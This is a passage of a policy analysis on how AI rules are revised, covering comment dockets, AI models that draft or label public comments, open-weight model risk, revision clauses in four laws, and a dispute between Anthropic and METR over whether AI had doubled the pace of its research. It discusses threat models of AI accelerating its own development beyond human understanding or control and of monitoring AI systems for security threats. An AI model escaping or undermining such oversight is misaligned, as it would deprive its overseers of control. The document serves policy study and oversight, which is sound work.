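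Organised campaigns make it even harder to count opinions. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* describes a consultation in which most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters. Tran and colleagues found two US comments, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small animation business, that shared almost every sentence. Deleting such copies makes sense when listing arguments, but it removes people who really hold the view.

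Organisations may also share text. Carvão and colleagues quote nearly identical words, "voluntary—rather than compulsory", from the software company ServiceNow and from Johnson & Johnson. Unless this is an error in the paper, the two comments probably had a common source and are not independent evidence of what businesses think.

AI could make copied opinions harder to spot. Spangher and colleagues asked AI models to comment on proposed rules and compared the results with what people had written. Only 18% to 30% of the AI feedback matched real comments. The AI feedback was also less specific, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models' comments agreed most with those from government and industry and least with those from labour unions, and telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew. If many people draft their comments this way, the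 comments as a whole will shift towards views the government already holds, even though each is filed under a different name.

### Machines that read the comments

Most large docket studies rely on software because few researchers can read 10,000 comments. Carvão and colleagues tested two AI models, which agreed on about 99% of labels for the type of organisation but only about 85% of labels for its outlook on AI. They then used the cheaper model for everything. The agreement doesn't show that either model was right, especially since both followed the same instructions. Carvão and colleagues instructed them to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. The government had asked how to sustain American dominance, so the label may partly measure how closely a commenter stuck to the question.

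The groups are also too broad to test whether positions follow interests. In the full count, "civil society" covers 9,318 of the 9,583 comments the researchers kept. It includes trade associations for any industry and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase, as well as individuals and charities. The 45 comments the researchers read closely are more useful for this purpose, but they are not a random sample.

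*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of sorting is more reliable for commenters' positions than for their main arguments. The study gave four AI models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. Measured against human labels, the models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule more than 90% of the time. When they named the main argument in their own words, all four gave matching answers for only 1.4% of comments. A list of categories written by nutrition experts raised this to 29.9%, but the models' accuracy on the main argument still ranged from 41% to 70%.

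The food docket was not about AI, and in some of the disagreements both labels were reasonable. Even so, an official can put more trust in a claim that most companies opposed a particular rule than in a claim about what worried the public most. Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven federal agencies already use AI to help analyse comments, so the choice of model could affect which arguments agency staff notice.

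### Advocacy or biased belief

Commenters' positions in the Action Plan docket followed their business interests fairly well. Technology companies and their investors took the same side on state laws, where a single national rule would save them all money. They mostly divided on open models according to what they sold. Anthropic's request for compulsory tests is the clearest exception to the overall pattern.

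This is much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, which concerns what people believe. A company's comment is usually written by staff whose job is to argue for the company, and a lawyer can make the best case for a client while knowing its weaknesses. In the anonymous 2023 survey, almost all the respondents from leading AI companies supported outside audits. Two years later, several of the same companies officially asked for lighter regulation. The contrast suggests that a company's comment may be a poor guide to what its own experts think, although someone can think a lab should have an audit without wanting the law to require it.

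Commenters also tend to know more about the issues that affect their interests. An investor in start-ups knows what compliance costs do to a company with ten employees, and an illustrator knows whether clients have stopped calling. Both could honestly report what they see and still take positions that match their interests. The lower citation rate among businesses is also ambiguous. Businesses may demand less proof of their own claims than of other people's, or they may rely on experience and internal data that they don't want to publish.

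Researchers could separate advocacy from biased belief by following the same companies over several years. Suppose a company stops releasing open models and begins to sell closed ones. If its comments start to describe open models as dangerous and no new evidence has appeared, its interests have probably changed its public position. Anonymous surveys of the same safety staff before and after the switch would show whether their beliefs had changed too. If only the comments changed, the company was advocating for its interests. If the staff also came to see open models as more dangerous, motivated reasoning would be a likely explanation.

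Officials reading a docket can't wait for that study, but they can separate what a commenter wants from its factual claims. True Ventures, for example, called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". The comment doesn't show whether the firm believes this, but officials can ask how much an assessment costs and check the answer with companies that have done one.

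## Can rules be revised quickly enough?

Revisable rules are worth having only if someone revises them in time. In the earlier worked example, the power to drop a control after a one-year study mattered far more than the choice between acting first and waiting. Since 2023, governments and companies have made several promises to revise their AI rules, and the outcomes of some are now known. Governments have changed course fairly quickly, but mostly for political and practical reasons rather than because of new evidence about the risks. The fastest response to evidence came from a company that sets its own trigger for action and decides for itself whether it has been reached.

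### The plan to monitor open models

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, to review the risks and benefits of large open models, whose weights anyone can download. The agency asked for comments in February 2024 and counted 332 written responses (NTIA, 2024), slightly more than the 326 in Aaronson and Moreno's comparison.

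Supporters of open models argue that small companies, researchers and non-profits can build on work they couldn't afford to do themselves. Safety researchers can study the weights directly, and a hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to an AI company. Opponents reply that a criminal can also download the model and train away its safety rules, and that the developer can't take it back.

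Both sides can accept all of this and still disagree about policy, because they may be comparing the danger with different alternatives. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) therefore focuses on marginal risk, which is the added risk from open weights compared with closed models or other existing tools.

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed with a search engine and textbooks, 12 with a closed model and 15 with an open one. The marginal risk of the open model is 5 in 1,000 compared with the search engine and textbooks, and 3 in 1,000 compared with the closed model. If the closed model stays on sale, a ban on releasing the open model's weights prevents only 3 successful attacks per 1,000 would-be attackers. An opponent of open release who quotes the 15 and a supporter who quotes the 3 could be using the same data.

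The comparison also changes over time. Once one open model has raised the figure to 15, a second model of equal ability adds almost nothing. If ten successive releases each add 1 in 1,000, the total rises by 10 in 1,000, though no release looked dangerous compared with the one before. A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against the risk on a fixed date, such as the start of 2024. But blocking the tenth model would still prevent only the last 1 in 1,000, since nobody can recall the other nine. Marginal risk correctly measures what a restriction would achieve today, but it is a poor guide to whether the government should have acted sooner.

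NTIA had no such figures. In its report, the agency called quantifying the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", even for someone who could perfectly predict how well future models would perform, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). In July 2024 it recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict the ones then available. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, summarised the reasoning as insufficient evidence to justify restrictions.

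Under the plan, officials would collect evidence about open models, evaluate it, and then act on the evaluations, restricting access to some models if necessary. This is close to what supporters of adaptive rules want, but the plan had a large gap because it left the government to work out later which findings would justify a restriction. NTIA also admitted that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future releases.

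The government had less than six months to build it before President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. That same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the best closed models at reasoning and was the kind of release officials were supposed to evaluate. The government's AI testing centre did publish an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but not until the end of September, more than eight months later. By then DeepSeek had released newer versions, and anyone who wanted R1 could already have downloaded it.

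Some of the monitoring therefore survived, and the AI Action Plan kept a role for the testing centre. But the plan also assigned NTIA to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It did not specify what evaluators would have to find before officials considered a restriction. The full scheme NTIA described in 2024 does not appear to have been built. In July 2026, restricting open models was still a proposal that AI companies were arguing about.

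The current policy may still be right, and someone who thinks the marginal risk is small can argue that the country lost very little. But the policy changed because of an election. The new administration would probably have supported open models whatever the monitoring had found, and a future one could restrict them just as abruptly.

### Revision clauses in four laws

A statute is harder to cancel than an executive order, and the drafters of recent AI laws expected their definitions to go out of date. The four laws below deal with this differently, and most of the important dates are still to come.

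| Law | When it takes effect | Next date to watch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | Full review due by August 2029 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | First recommendations on definitions due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits begin in 2028 |

The AI Act has the most flexible design. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission can change that threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, instead of a new law. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. A new threshold could therefore take effect within about six months of the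 Commission adopting it.

The Commission appears not to have used this power, and it may not have needed to. The Act also lets the Commission designate individual models below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't risky enough to count. The power to designate models helps with the problem Ansari described, in which a smaller model gains dangerous abilities by computing for longer when it answers. But someone has to notice the model first, and a company that stays under the threshold has little reason to point it out.

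The EU has revised the Act through the ordinary legislative procedure instead. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, were due to meet new requirements from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays these requirements until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were behind schedule.

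That was a sensible reason to delay, and it shows that the EU can act in under nine months when a deadline is close and businesses want more time. But the EU was not responding to evidence about whether the requirements reduce harm. Little such evidence could have existed, because the requirements had not yet started to apply, and the delay means that the evidence a review would use will also arrive later.

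California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each year the state's Department of Technology has to assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it can't change them itself. New California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so if the department recommends a new definition at the end of 2026 and legislators pass it in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028. A year's delay is long but probably tolerable for a definition based on computing power, though it would be much too long if evaluators found an urgent danger.

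New York also revised its law through bargaining, before it took effect and before anyone had filed a report. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of more than $100 million in spending on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version uses California's revenue figure instead. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers, and that office could learn from the reports it receives.

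A later review might need to fix the revenue test, because a small company, or one that gives its models away, could train a very capable model and avoid the main duties. But revenue is easy to check, the test spares start-ups, and no better test has wide support.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The first audits will come in 2028, and until then legislators in other states have little to learn from the law. A state that copies the requirement in 2027 will rely on the same expert opinion that Illinois did.

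Nobody has yet used any of these laws' own revision procedures to change a threshold in response to evidence. It is too early to call this a failure, since two of the laws have not taken effect and California's first deadline is still weeks away. The changes made so far suggest that legislators act faster on complaints about cost and timing than on scheduled reviews, probably because complaints come from people pressing for a change.

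### A company that judges its own trigger

Companies can revise their own rules much faster. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, dates from 2023. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions that took effect within ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. The company posts a marked-up copy of each version showing what changed.

A company that can revise its rules quickly can correct bad ones, but it can also weaken inconvenient ones. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and to the review of the reports themselves. Some or all of these changes may have been improvements. Outsiders can use the marked-up copies to see what the company changed, but it is harder for them to tell whether it changed a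 threshold because of new evidence or because it was about to reach the old one.

The threshold for automated research is meant to give warning that AI is speeding up its own development, which could leave people less able to understand or control the process. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. The policy applies if the company observes or expects this.

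METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had already disagreed with Anthropic over evidence on this subject. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the company's February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic's report relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR based its own view that the risk was low mostly on later evidence about the model, including tests it had run itself.

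The August report led to a more difficult dispute. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

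METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The two sides were therefore closer than the headline disagreement suggests, and differed mainly over how Anthropic should have described an estimate that was almost exactly at the threshold.

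### Why the same data gave different answers

No study of AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later and more detailed *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how wide the uncertainty is. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

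In METR's main statistical analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. This result would trigger the policy if a one-in-four chance of a doubling was enough, but not if a doubling had to be more likely than not. Two experts could therefore agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the company had met the threshold, because they assumed different standards of proof.

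The 40% figure also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The interval doesn't reflect the choice of which models to include, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed.

Experts also have to decide what to compare the pace with. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace by October. If the pace had doubled, other causes such as hiring would alone have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, so the actual pace would be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7 times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic's policy compares the pace both with what the company would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. On these rough figures, a doubling of the old rate could satisfy the second comparison but fail the first.

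Other estimates are much larger but measure different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and estimated that AI had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress, according to the policy. Faster researchers may still have to wait for computing power, or may use the time they save to try ideas that don't work.

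Experts at METR also interpreted the evidence differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the October assessment and the policy's text that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Her conclusion is compatible with METR's more cautious statement about July, because three months had passed.

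### From disagreement to decision

Anthropic's stated position changed quickly in the autumn. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so some of its statements appear in filings for investors.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Amended filing | The company "may imminently meet" it |
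| 5 November | METR's review | The company had plausibly met it by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | The company has met it |

The last two entries are consistent. The first is about one model, while in the filing of 10 November the company bases its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Waiting for observed results would have been slower, because benchmark scores for a finished model reflect research done months earlier. In its filing of 2 November, the company admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

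Acting on expectations solves the problem of late evidence but makes the decision harder to check. METR could at least examine the acceleration in the company's existing data. A forecast depends on assumptions about models that don't exist yet, and Anthropic does not say in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom. Anthropic may have disclosed it in a filing because a company selling shares can be sued for hiding an important risk from investors, while it is harder to sue over a voluntary safety policy.

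Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's concern is serious, because if the evidence helped rivals automate their own research, publishing it could bring about the danger that the threshold is supposed to warn of. But the details are also commercially valuable, which gives Anthropic another reason to withhold them.

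Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which is better than relying on Anthropic's alone but worse than seeing the data. A government could reduce this problem by giving its own evaluators confidential access to the data. Mowshowitz goes further and backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

Anthropic has a motive to delay admitting that it has met a safety threshold, because the admission invites scrutiny. But telling investors that its research is accelerating could also raise the value of its shares, so its interests don't settle whether to believe the company.

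In August, Anthropic said it would not release a more powerful internal model, "Model 2", but was not slowing development in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for steps such as recording critical development activity and using AI to look for security threats from both people and AI systems. It also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In the filing of 10 November, the company said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

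On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next model in an essay that also called for new AI guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), the company moved the start of the main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow time to work on security. The announcement came 20 days after the filing, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community at the time, and that its shares rose on the news.

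METR thinks Anthropic may already have met the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the filing that reported this. That delay is much shorter than California's yearly cycle or the wait for the EU's review in 2029. But if Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made about as much progress in those four months as it would previously have made in eight. A trigger for this kind of risk has to work faster than one for air pollution, and while experts still disagree.

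Rules could attach different duties to different levels of confidence. A rule could require a company to record its AI systems' research activity and give an outside evaluator full access as soon as a doubling is plausible, say at a one-in-four chance. More expensive steps, such as delaying a training run, could wait until the evaluator thinks a doubling is more likely than not. The rule would also have to say whose estimate counts when the company and the evaluator disagree. The dispute over whether Anthropic's figure was 1.97 or 2 would not have affected the recording and access duties, because both organisations already agreed that a doubling was plausible.
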